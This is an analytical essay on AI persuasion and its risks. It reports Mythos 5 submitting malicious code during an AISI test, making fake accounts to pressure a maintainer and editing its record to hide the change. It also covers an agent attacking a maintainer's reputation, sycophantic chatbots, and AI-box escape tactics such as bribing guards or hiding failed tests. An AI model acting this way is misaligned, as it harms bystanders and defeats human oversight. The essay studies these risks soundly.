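Velez and colleagues studied one issue, basic income, for eight weeks. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and the researchers expect a smaller effect on a more polarised issue. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a determined company could also train a model to be persuasive or feed it biased sources. It could also slant answers on many subjects at once, which would give it far more chances to influence users but would also give outside auditors more to find. Participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers paid them to use the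 chatbot, so they may have related to it differently from how people relate to an assistant they have confided in for years. Finally, the sender chose the topic, so the experiment provides little evidence about advice on subjects that users bring up themselves, such as what to buy.

### Choosing a book

Every time shoppers ask for a recommendation, they give the sender a chance to influence them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book they expected to receive afterwards from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top, and the rest talked to one of five leading language models.

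| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

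Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote. The labels reduced the effect by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Hiding the promotion weakened it here too, cutting the sender's gain over the search page by about half, but the chatbot still nearly doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book.

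The models praised the sponsored books and either added caveats to the others or described them briefly and without enthusiasm. They rarely invented facts. People chose sponsored books more often in conversations where the model criticized the alternatives more, although the researchers did not assign these tactics at random. The models manipulated shoppers mostly through emphasis and omission, which is hard to catch because shoppers don't notice when praise is missing.

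After choosing, each person could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot produced real conviction, since people it steered valued their books as much as anyone else did. But the result also shows that the choice mattered little to most people, who took the dollar even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40.

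This is probably one reason the effect was so much larger than in the basic income experiment. If readers score books out of 100, and the gap between a reader's two favourites is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5 points, a 3-point push towards the second book changes the choice of 60% of readers. If the gap between supporting and opposing a policy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 points, the same push changes the position of only 3% of people. A political view is also tied to other beliefs and to friends who share it, while few people have any stake in which of two unfamiliar novels they read.

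The shoppers also had less to check the advice against, because the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere and each of the chatbot's catalogue searches returned only five books. Nobody has tested the same chatbot on a cheap purchase and a political view under equal conditions, so we can't say how much each difference contributes. The experiment also didn't cover purchases that people think hard about, such as a pension or a car.

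### Fraud needs only one action

Fraud suits the strengths of language models better than political persuasion does. The victim only needs to believe for a minute that an email came from the payroll office and click, without changing their mind about anything important. The sender can write to thousands of people and needs only a few to respond.

The largest recent test of personalised AI phishing was part of a university's staff training in recognising fraudulent emails. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent messages to 7,741 people. Some received a generic email written by a person or a model. Others received a personalised email written by language models, which ran on the researchers' own computers and used public information about the recipient. A smaller number received personalised emails written by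 people.

Recipients clicked on the link in 3.9% of the generic emails, 10.0% of those personalised by AI and 24.2% of those personalised by people. The AI-written emails could still be the most profitable, because each cost only about three cents, or about 30 cents per click. If a person earning $15 an hour spent ten minutes on each email, each click would cost about $10, even at the higher click rate.

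They may also have improved since. Czybik and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound, because they used freely available models and made no special effort to optimise the emails. In a much smaller experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated emails. The rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% in the control group. But the experiment had only 101 participants, about 25 in each group. With so few people, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 73%, so the experiment can't show that the machine and the experts were equally good. The high rates may also reflect how the participants came to receive the emails, which makes the university's figures a better guide to an ordinary inbox.

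For an organisation, though, the rate per person understates the risk. If twenty employees each have a 3.9% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 55%, by the formula for repeated attacks on an agent. If each has a 10% chance, it is 88%.

Personal details make an email more convincing only if they are correct. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge emails that GPT-4o had written using four levels of information about their jobs, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Each added level raised by 28% the odds that someone would say they would open the link, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. But a wrong detail, or a request that would normally arrive some other way, made people suspicious. The participants knew that every email was fake and only stated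 what they would do, so the study is more useful for explaining why messages convince people than for predicting how many will click.

In romance scams, a stranger builds a relationship over weeks or months before asking for money, often through a fake investment. Trafficked people held in guarded compounds do much of this work. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared a human operator with an AI agent over seven days of conversation, without telling participants that one of their partners was a machine. They trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. A week is short for such a scam, and complying with a request in a study is much less serious than handing over one's savings. Still, the result suggests that building the relationship, which now takes a great deal of labour, may soon take much less.

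Defenders have some advantages that voters and shoppers lack. An email filter can use a language model as well, and in the experiment with 101 participants, a separate test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly and raised no false alarms. An organisation can also arrange its systems so that a click does little damage, for instance by requiring a second person to approve any change to a supplier's bank details. This protects against well-written and badly written emails alike. (It doesn't help someone who falls in love with a fraudster and sends their own money.)

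### The fake accounts of Mythos 5

In all of these experiments, somebody had told the AI to persuade, but in July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive and pressure a stranger without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project during one attempt, apparently to complete its task. It then created several fake accounts and used them to press the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

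The maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering what had happened, and found no evidence of real-world harm. Ten of the 122 runs with seven models included actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

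The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means, although the agent misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. A model that extends a hacking exercise to a bystander is quite different from an office assistant that starts to bully its users.

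It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was a real person. In its reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulated environment and added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked directly, the model increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person. When left to continue the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 pieces of added evidence. Adding an explicit note not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 cases. Several other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

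The incident is therefore good evidence that a model can turn to deception and social pressure on its own to pursue a goal unrelated to persuasion. It is poor evidence of skill, since there was only one main target, who wasn't convinced. AISI adds that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on people being alert.

Anthropic (2026) recounts a separate case that arose outside any test. The maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This goes slightly beyond a message in the sense used here, because the agent could impose a real penalty by damaging his reputation, whereas the fake accounts could only create the appearance that several people agreed.

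### Delusion and dependence

The most serious reported harm to individual readers has come from chatbot conversations that were not meant to persuade anyone. In August 2025 *The New York Times* reconstructed the case of a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, who talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks. He came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether this was real, and it reassured him each time. He stopped believing it after he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him that it was almost certainly false.

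Such a conversation could easily go wrong because a model writes each reply to fit everything that came before, including its own earlier enthusiastic replies. Developers also train models partly on replies that people liked, which tends to reward agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had become too flattering. The user meanwhile takes the chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation, though it largely repeats the user's own views. Opportunities for influence were scarce in the covert campaign about basic income, but they are almost unlimited here because the reader keeps coming back.

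Dependence is a broader and vaguer category. It includes feeling distressed without a chatbot, letting it make one's decisions, and seeing less of friends because of it. Heavy use alone doesn't show that anything is wrong, and some users say a chatbot helped them through a lonely period.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indications of possible suicidal planning. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with an unknown overlap. In January 2026, Anthropic published a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found a severe potential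 to distort the user's picture of reality in roughly one conversation in 1,300. The two companies' figures can't be compared directly, because OpenAI measured the share of users and Anthropic the share of conversations. Both relied on software that searches text for signs and cannot diagnose anyone.

None of these figures shows that chatbots caused the problems. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, more than two and a half million of them would have it. So 560,000 users could show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week even if chatbots had no effect on mental health.

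Psychiatrists disagree about what happens in individual cases. Sceptics point out that delusions have long featured the technology of the day, such as radio and television, and that someone becoming manic may well sleep little and type all night. They think the long conversations are often a symptom. Others think that a chatbot differs from a radio because it answers, and that its agreement can strengthen a belief that would otherwise have faded, or perhaps start one. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023, before most of the publicised cases, that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. The two accounts can be true of different people, or of the same person at different stages.

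An experiment could in principle separate cause from effect, but randomly assigning people to hundreds of hours of flattery would be unethical. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a milder version in 2025 with nearly 1,000 people over four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

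Such cases deserve attention even though eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect on average, because an average can hide rare, extreme effects. Suppose that using a chatbot has no effect on 9,999 people in 10,000 and shifts the beliefs of the remaining person by ten standard deviations, enough to wreck a life. The average shift would be 0.001 standard deviations, far too small for Velez and colleagues to have detected. A trial with 1,000 users would have less than a 10% chance of including even one such person, but there would be 80,000 among 800 million users.

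Trials are also likely to miss these people because they recruit people who are well enough to fill in surveys, and usually limit or standardise the conversations. The recruiter in Canada talked to the chatbot for an average of about 14 hours a day. News reports describe the people who came to harm but leave out the millions who talked to the same chatbot and were fine. Developers can see both groups in their records, but the records alone can't show what would have happened to anyone without the chatbot.

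## Whether a confined AI could talk its way out

A fraudster can write to thousands of strangers and needs only a few to respond. A confined AI would have only a handful of readers, all chosen with care and all aware that it might want to get out. "Boxing" an AI means running it on a computer with no link to the outside world except a narrow channel, such as a text screen, through which its keepers talk to it. The gatekeeper is the person who decides whether to release it. The argument that boxing will fail has four steps:

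1. A confined AI is useful only if somebody reads what it writes.
2. What it writes can influence whoever reads it.
3. An AI far more capable than its reader would find the words that make the reader release it.
4. A box therefore won't hold such an AI if it wants to leave.

The first step is hard to dispute, since a box that lets nothing out is useless. The second is true of anyone who can read. The argument depends mostly on the third, which claims both that some message would make this particular gatekeeper open the box and that the AI could find it. As with the turnstile, whether such a message exists depends on the reader, and the sender's ability affects only whether it can find that message.

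The gatekeeper's choice to release the AI is a single decision, which is only the second degree of effect. But the AI would need nothing more from the gatekeeper, because it could act for itself once outside.

### How the argument developed

Engineers studied confinement long before people worried about persuasive machines. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how customers could use somebody else's program without letting it leak their data. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the resulting rules, none of which covers a person who reads the output. The first is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. If it does call one that its owner can't trust, that program must be confined too.

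In 2002, people were proposing to build an AI and keep it confined until it convinced them that it was friendly. Yudkowsky saw the people around the AI as the central problem. He replied on a mailing list that it could influence their minds, however good the digital and physical security was.

*The leakproof singularity* (2009) reports a talk in which the philosopher David Chalmers proposed developing AI inside simulated worlds with no "red pills", or ways out, a term from the film *The Matrix*. In a paper the following year, Chalmers conceded that a perfectly leakproof world was impossible or pointless, because anyone who watches it receives information from it. An AI vastly more intelligent than people could talk to them or read what they had written, and work out from that what would persuade them to release it.

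Chalmers therefore wanted to keep information from getting in as well as out. The keepers would not talk to the AI or give it human texts, and they would remove any quirks that might reveal its world had been designed. Even then, Chalmers expected a superintelligence to escape if it wanted to, but thought the precautions could give people time to study earlier and weaker systems. Training a language model breaks the rule about texts from the start, because the model learns from an enormous amount of human writing.

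A less drastic proposal is the Oracle AI, which LessWrong's *Oracle AI* defines as a superintelligent system that only answers questions and can't otherwise act in the world. LessWrong credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), including the possibility that the oracle would manipulate its questioners. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, but still dangerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom separated physical containment from limits on the information that leaves the box, and regarded restrictions on an AI's abilities as temporary and auxiliary measures at best.

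All of these writers doubted that a box would hold a superintelligence, basing their doubt on reasoning about what such a mind could do. Yudkowsky also tried an informal experiment.

### The AI-box games

The games grew out of a conversation Yudkowsky kept having. Someone would suggest keeping an AI on a sealed computer, Yudkowsky would say the AI would talk its way out, and the other person would insist they could just say no. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, with the other person as gatekeeper. A gatekeeper who did not let the AI out would win $10.

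Nathan Russell accepted Yudkowsky's challenge in March 2002 and let him out. David McFadzean knew about that result but still couldn't imagine what even a superhuman AI could say to change his mind. He played Yudkowsky in July for $20 and let him out too.

The players in these two games had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky then wrote fuller rules for anybody who wanted to repeat them:

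- The AI's player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking them into typing the words doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, and can't consult friends or arrange to destroy the AI if it argues for its freedom.
- The AI's player decides how every test turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can supply one, and if the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the game skips ahead a week.
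- The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and stepping out of character.
- Neither player reveals anything except the result, unless both agree.

The ban on real bribes and threats makes the game a test of a message alone. Yudkowsky explained the secrecy in a July 2002 email. He expected that people who saw a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them, and that they would find it harder to reason themselves into feeling safe if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper.

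Yudkowsky recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that people later offered far larger stakes, including one of $5,000. He checked that the challengers could afford to lose and played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He then stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. The only hint he has given about his method is that it involved no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

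The gatekeeper who lost the first of these three games later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money and was curious about the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anybody with a serious reason to win. *AI-box experiment*, a sceptical wiki article, quotes Russell Wallace, who won as gatekeeper. Wallace treated the question of release as serious throughout, but was never close to agreeing to it.

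### Later players

Others have since taken the AI's part, with mixed results. A player called Tuxedage lost one game as the AI, beat a gatekeeper called SoundLogic, and then lost the next two games. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage credits the win to careful preparation, a fast pace and emotional pressure suited to the opponent. Tuxedage doubts that any easy trigger works on everyone, but thinks each person may have one that is hard to find. Tuxedage also says the gatekeeper should win by default.

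When readers asked whether releasing the AI still seemed right, SoundLogic thought about it and said no, describing a phase of wanting to let the AI out. Most of the effect in the persuasion trials also wore off. That would offer little protection with a real AI, because its keepers couldn't count on being able to undo the release.

In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, a player who had thought losing was impossible describes giving in after about four hours. No money was at stake, and the two players lived together, so the person playing the AI already knew the gatekeeper well. The game left the gatekeeper exhausted and less confident of resisting manipulation in ordinary life.

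*Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* describes a game in which the AI's player gave up, and in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI's player ran out of time after two hours and twenty minutes. The gatekeeper in the second game acted like a bureaucrat, ruling out some tests as illegal and delaying other requests to check with a colleague. Meanwhile, the AI obtained the medical databases of 500 American hospitals, live video from people's phones and permission to release nanobots of its own design into the atmosphere. The gatekeeper still won under the rules, but formal release might not matter to a real AI that had been given all that.

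Yudkowsky's prediction about transcripts has also had a small test. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) discusses winning at length. In the most popular comment, a reader recalled the prediction and then reacted as Yudkowsky had predicted, saying that anybody worried about an unfriendly AI would never do what that gatekeeper did.

### What the games are worth as evidence

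Yudkowsky fairly calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even in a random sample of five games, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and his opponents were not chosen at random. His stated policy was to play only people who favoured boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, though the three later challengers seemed to him merely curious. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* nevertheless reports that he was "often" able to convince gatekeepers, and doesn't mention the two losses.

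Nobody knows how many other games people have played. A gatekeeper who just refuses for two hours has little to report, and one commenter on the four-hour game, who had won as gatekeeper, suspected that most such wins go unreported. According to *Bah, everyone wants to be the gatekeeper. What we NEED are AIs*, plenty of people want to guard the box, but hardly anybody wants to play the AI.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell why a gatekeeper gave in. Some sceptics suspect private bribes. Others suggest that gatekeepers who worry about AI may open the box so that the public will take the danger more seriously, a motive that would make no sense with a real AI. Someone read the log of SoundLogic's game and confirmed that both players had kept to the rules, and other players could use a trusted witness too. Publishing every transcript could change how people play. The gatekeeper who lost after four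 hours had said private things, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without the promise of secrecy.

The rules help the AI. A real gatekeeper could end the conversation, take time to decide and ask colleagues, and wouldn't have to take the AI's word for the result of an experiment. Most importantly, a real gatekeeper would believe that the wrong decision might be a catastrophe, whereas everybody in the games knew that the AI was a person in a chat room. Two commenters offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that they could play gatekeeper without releasing the AI.

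In other respects the game is harder for the AI than reality would be. A human plays the AI, has only a few hours, and wins only if the gatekeeper explicitly agrees to release it. The player also can't offer anything of real value. A gatekeeper with a sick child might respond very differently to a treatment that doctors could test than to a player's words "here is a cure".

These differences point in opposite directions, and nobody can say which matter more. If the players' accounts are true, the games show that being sure nothing could persuade you is a poor guide to whether something will. Yudkowsky set out to challenge that confidence, and a few releases are enough to undermine it. The games don't provide an estimate of how often a careful keeper would release a dangerous machine.

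Experiments could use a language model instead of a person to play the confined AI. *I Want to Break Free!* (2024) studied persuasion between language models in a social hierarchy, but it had models on both sides, so it can't measure how well a person would resist. The trials in which models out-argued debaters had human readers, but those readers had no reason to resist. The closest real event may be Mythos 5's attempt to get its code past the maintainer of a software project, who was a kind of gatekeeper and refused.

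Some players think the scenario is out of date, since companies now connect their models to the internet within months. A commenter on the four-hour game disagreed, pointing out that company staff are gatekeepers too when they read what a model writes and decide whether it is safe to release. The commenter suspected that many of them overestimate how hard they would be to deceive.

### A message from space

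The same argument applies to a message from another civilisation, except that the keepers would have to build the AI before they could confine it. The physicist Richard Carrigan argued in 2004 and 2006 that signals from space might need decontaminating, and suggested studying them on quarantined computers. Hippke and Learned argue in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (2018) that quarantine can't guarantee that a complex message is safe.

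They first argue that a hostile civilisation would need far fewer resources to send a harmful message than a fleet of warships, and that people could not check the sender's intentions.

People can read a simple message without a computer. Hippke and Learned give the example of a 2017 puzzle of 1,902,341 bits. That number is the product of the primes 7, 359 and 757, which suggests that the bits form seven pictures of 359 by 757 dots. Anybody could print the pictures on paper, and any harm would then come from their meaning. For instance, a false threat to blow up the Sun might cause panic. If amateurs could also pick up the signal, no government could keep it secret.

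Longer messages are harder to handle. The sender might compress one to save transmission time and include instructions for unpacking it. Nobody could carry out billions of instructions by hand, so a computer would have to run code written by strangers. Even TeX, a system for typesetting equations, is a full programming language.

Hippke and Learned imagine a message that claims to contain a galactic library, in the form of an AI that will learn our language and answer questions. A cautious government runs it on a computer on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The keepers have to talk to it, or there would be no point in running it. It offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power. That seems a reasonable trade, but after accepting it the keepers have no obvious point at which to refuse further requests. The cure might be a design for nanobots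 that nobody understands.

If the keepers refuse, the AI can approach them one at a time. Late at night it might offer a guard a treatment that would save his daughter. It might claim that a fault in its box is causing it terrible pain, which would make people ask whether they had any right to hold it. The guards go home after their shifts, and sooner or later one might talk to the press. A public movement or a cult could then demand the AI's release, and a democratic government might have to give way. A dictatorship could resist for longer, but dictatorships fall too in the end. Hippke and Learned conclude that the AI will eventually get out.

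The argument is weaker for a message that only needs unpacking, because its keepers don't have to run the sender's program as it stands. If the method were simple enough, they could write their own program that did only that job, much as engineers build parsers that can only accept or reject input. The argument is stronger for a message that has to run as an open-ended program to be of any use. A program on the Moon could also adapt to its readers by learning from every conversation, whereas the distant sender of a fixed text would know nothing about them and might wait centuries for a reply.

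The offers also complicate what counts as a message. A working cure is information, but it is also very valuable to whoever receives it, so the AI can trade it for its release. A keeper who accepts may understand the trade fully and still make a terrible mistake.

Hippke and Learned argue that certainty is impossible, but they still "strongly encourage" people to read the message rather than destroy it. They consider the risk very small and the possible benefit very large.

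### Does a small risk become a certainty?

The last step of their argument is that an AI with some chance of escaping in each period will eventually escape. That is true if the chance stays the same. If the chance is 1% each year, the probability that the AI is still confined after *n* years is 0.99^*n*. It is more likely than not to have escaped after 69 years, and 99% likely to have escaped after 459.

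But the chances can stay above zero and still shrink. Let *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on be the chance of escape in each year, given that the AI is still confined when the year begins. It stays confined for *n* years with probability

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

If no yearly chance of escape is 100%, this product falls to zero only if those chances add up to infinity. If their sum is finite, the AI may stay confined for ever, and its chance of ever escaping is at most that sum. For example, if the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the sum is 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, so the AI's chance of ever escaping is at most 2%.

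The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the chance is 1% divided by the number of the year, so it is 1% in year one, 0.5% in year two, about 0.33% in year three and 0.25% in year four.

| Time | 1% every year | 1% divided by the year's number | 1%, halving every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.6% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 100 years | 63% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 years | 99.996% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
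| for ever | certain | certain | 2.0% |

In the middle column, escape is certain in the long run, but it doesn't become more likely than not for almost 10^30 years.

Hippke and Learned give no reason to expect the yearly chance of escape to stay constant, fall or rise. It might fall if the keepers learned to inspect the AI and tighten the box, or rise as the AI came to know its guards, the guards grew used to it and the movement outside gained support. The risk also depends on the number of boxes. If a hundred laboratories each ran an independent 1% risk per year, the chance that at least one AI escaped within a year would be 63%, the same as for one box over a century.

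Some boxes need to hold for just a limited time. Chalmers wanted one only for an initial period of study. If the chance of escape is 1% a year, the chance over five years is 4.9%. That is far from inevitable, though whether it is acceptable depends on how much harm an escape would do.

### Does a winning message exist?

Calculations of this kind assume that the AI has some chance of getting out each year, which means assuming that some message would work. The AI's greater intelligence doesn't show that such a message exists. There may be no message that would lead the gatekeeper to open the box, at least in the time available.

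Being cleverer than the reader doesn't always help. One commenter on Tuxedage's report compared the game to persuading a two-year-old who hates you to eat vegetables. The adult is far more intelligent but may still fail, because the child doesn't follow the argument or doesn't care. Another commenter pointed to prisons, where inmates talk to guards every day and very few talk their way out. The comparison is imperfect because prisoners aren't vastly more capable than their guards, and some guards do help inmates escape. Still, it suggests that a firm rule, watching colleagues and a serious penalty can make people hard to persuade.

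Yudkowsky first replies that a gatekeeper who can't imagine a convincing argument has searched for one and found nothing, which doesn't mean that none exists. A better searcher might find one, just as the adversary program found a way to beat KataGo that expert players had missed.

That is a good reply to an overconfident gatekeeper, but it doesn't supply the missing premise. If a search for a persuasive message fails, such a message may still exist, or there may be none. Determining which is true requires evidence about how people respond to the best possible messages, and no experiment has had a sender capable of writing them.

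Defenders of the argument reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever trusts the box, because nobody can verify that no message would persuade the gatekeeper. A gatekeeper, unlike the date parser, has no table of states to check. Human actors could test a candidate for weeks and would find only the weaknesses that humans can exploit. Someone who was immune in March might also be vulnerable by July because of a sick child or a grievance against the company.

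Nobody can rule out a message that would persuade a gatekeeper to let the AI out, which is a strong reason not to rely entirely on one person's resolve. It is a weaker reason to predict that the person will give in, because nobody can verify that such a message exists either. The system's owner can still decide how much depends on the gatekeeper's resolve. A gatekeeper without a key can't let the AI out, whatever it says, although the AI may then try to reach someone who has one.

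## Guarantees a weaker reader can have against a stronger sender

A gatekeeper who does hold a key can still decide in advance how much evidence to demand before using it. Economists and computer scientists have proved how much protection such rules give, and some of the proofs hold against senders of unlimited ability. But the proofs make assumptions about the reader that real readers often fail to meet.

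### How far a sender can move a careful judge

Suppose a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts anyone whose probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants every defendant convicted and can choose which investigation to run, but must report its result honestly, and the judge knows which one it was. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), worked out the prosecutor's best choice.

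Without an investigation, the judge acquits everybody. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, an investigation that always found the truth would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor does better with one that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An implicated defendant is then guilty with a probability of exactly 50%, so the judge convicts all 60, knowing that 30 of them are innocent.

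No investigation could do better than 60%, because a rational reader's belief after a message, averaged over all the messages that might arrive, must equal the belief the reader started with. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow, on average, should be more confident today. Economists call this condition Bayes plausibility, which *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (2022) defines formally. In the courtroom example, the reader's belief ends at 50% in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%, which averages to the initial 30%.

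Now let *p* be the reader's starting belief, *t* the belief at which the reader acts, and *q* the chance that a message lifts the belief to *t* or higher. Those cases contribute at least *qt* to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So *qt* is at most *p*, and

*q* ≤ *p*/*t*.

If the judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and convicts at 0.5 or above, the prosecutor can secure a conviction with probability at most 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives the same maximum from a graph and shows that the prosecutor gains nothing by choosing the investigation if the judge starts at 0.5 or above.

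A gatekeeper can be much stricter than this judge. Suppose a gatekeeper thinks a confined AI has a 0.1% chance of being safe to release, and will release it only if that chance rises to 99%. By the gatekeeper's own estimate, the AI's chance of being released is at most 0.001/0.99, or about 0.1%. At most 1% of those releases would be mistakes, so the chance of releasing an unsafe AI is at most about one in 100,000.

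The bound doesn't weaken as the conversation gets longer. If the gatekeeper stops listening as soon as the belief reaches 99%, the average belief at the end is still 0.1%, and the same calculation applies. A confined AI's chance of ever persuading this gatekeeper to let it out therefore stays at about 0.1%, whereas Hippke and Learned expected a confined AI to get out eventually.

### Why a rational reader can afford to listen

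The prosecutor's investigation doesn't leave the judge worse off. A judge who acquits everyone gets 70 cases in 100 right. With the investigation, the judge convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so the total is still 70. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers a rational reader's expected payoff. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

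The proof needs only one line. Let *P*(*m*) be the probability of receiving message *m*, and *U*(*a*, *m*) the expected payoff of action *a* once the reader knows *m*. Then

Σ *P*(*m*) · max *U*(*a*, *m*) ≥ max Σ *P*(*m*) · *U*(*a*, *m*),

where each sum runs over messages and each maximum over actions. On the left, the reader picks the best action after seeing each message. On the right, the reader picks one action in advance and sticks to it. The left side can't be smaller, because a reader who has seen the message can still take the action they would have taken anyway.

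The theorem concerns averages, so it is consistent with the judge convicting 30 innocent people. It also assumes that reading changes only what the reader knows, but a company known to read ransom demands may receive more of them. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that gathering evidence before acting is rational only when it makes your action depend on the answer to a question. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who puts a risk somewhere between 1% and 20% and can't narrow it down. Many people's beliefs about a confined superintelligence are probably imprecise in this way.

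### Where the reader's reckoning goes wrong

The more serious problem for a gatekeeper, though, is the assumptions that Good's theorem shares with the *p*/*t* bound. One is that the reader knows how the sender chooses its messages. Suppose a safe AI passes a test 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 50% of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds that the AI is safe by 90/50, or 1.8. Now suppose an unsafe AI takes the test about 40 times and shows the gatekeeper only its 20 passes. A gatekeeper who thinks those were the only tests will multiply the odds by 1.8^20, or about 127,000, and raise their probability that the AI is safe from 0.1% to 99.2%.

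Every result the gatekeeper saw was genuine, but the AI hid its failures. A gatekeeper who knew this would hardly change their mind after seeing 20 passes, because any AI can collect that many if it tries often enough. The bound still holds for that gatekeeper, but it doesn't protect one who misunderstands the sender, and a more capable sender is easier to misunderstand.

The reader also has to be able to work out what a message implies. A blueprint may contain everything that determines whether a machine is dangerous, but engineers could study it for a year without finding out. They would then have to rely on the sender's explanation. People also make systematic errors when they revise their beliefs. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) models a reader who distorts each new belief and starts from the distorted one when the next message comes, so errors can build up. For example, a gatekeeper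 who becomes a little more confident after each piece of good news but ignores equally strong bad news would become 99% confident after a long run of weak hints, half good and half bad.

Finally, the calculation needs a starting belief for every possibility that matters. Tadepalli, who applied Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to persuasive AI in *Bayesian persuasion*, expects that listing the possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most cases. A gatekeeper may have thought hard about whether the AI is safe but never about whether it can suffer, or whether a rival laboratory is about to release something worse. The gatekeeper then has no *p* for those possibilities to put in the formula. A message that raises one of them may also lower *t*, because someone who normally demands 99% certainty may accept far less if waiting looks terrible. The players who let the AI out in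 the AI-box games may never have believed that it was safe.

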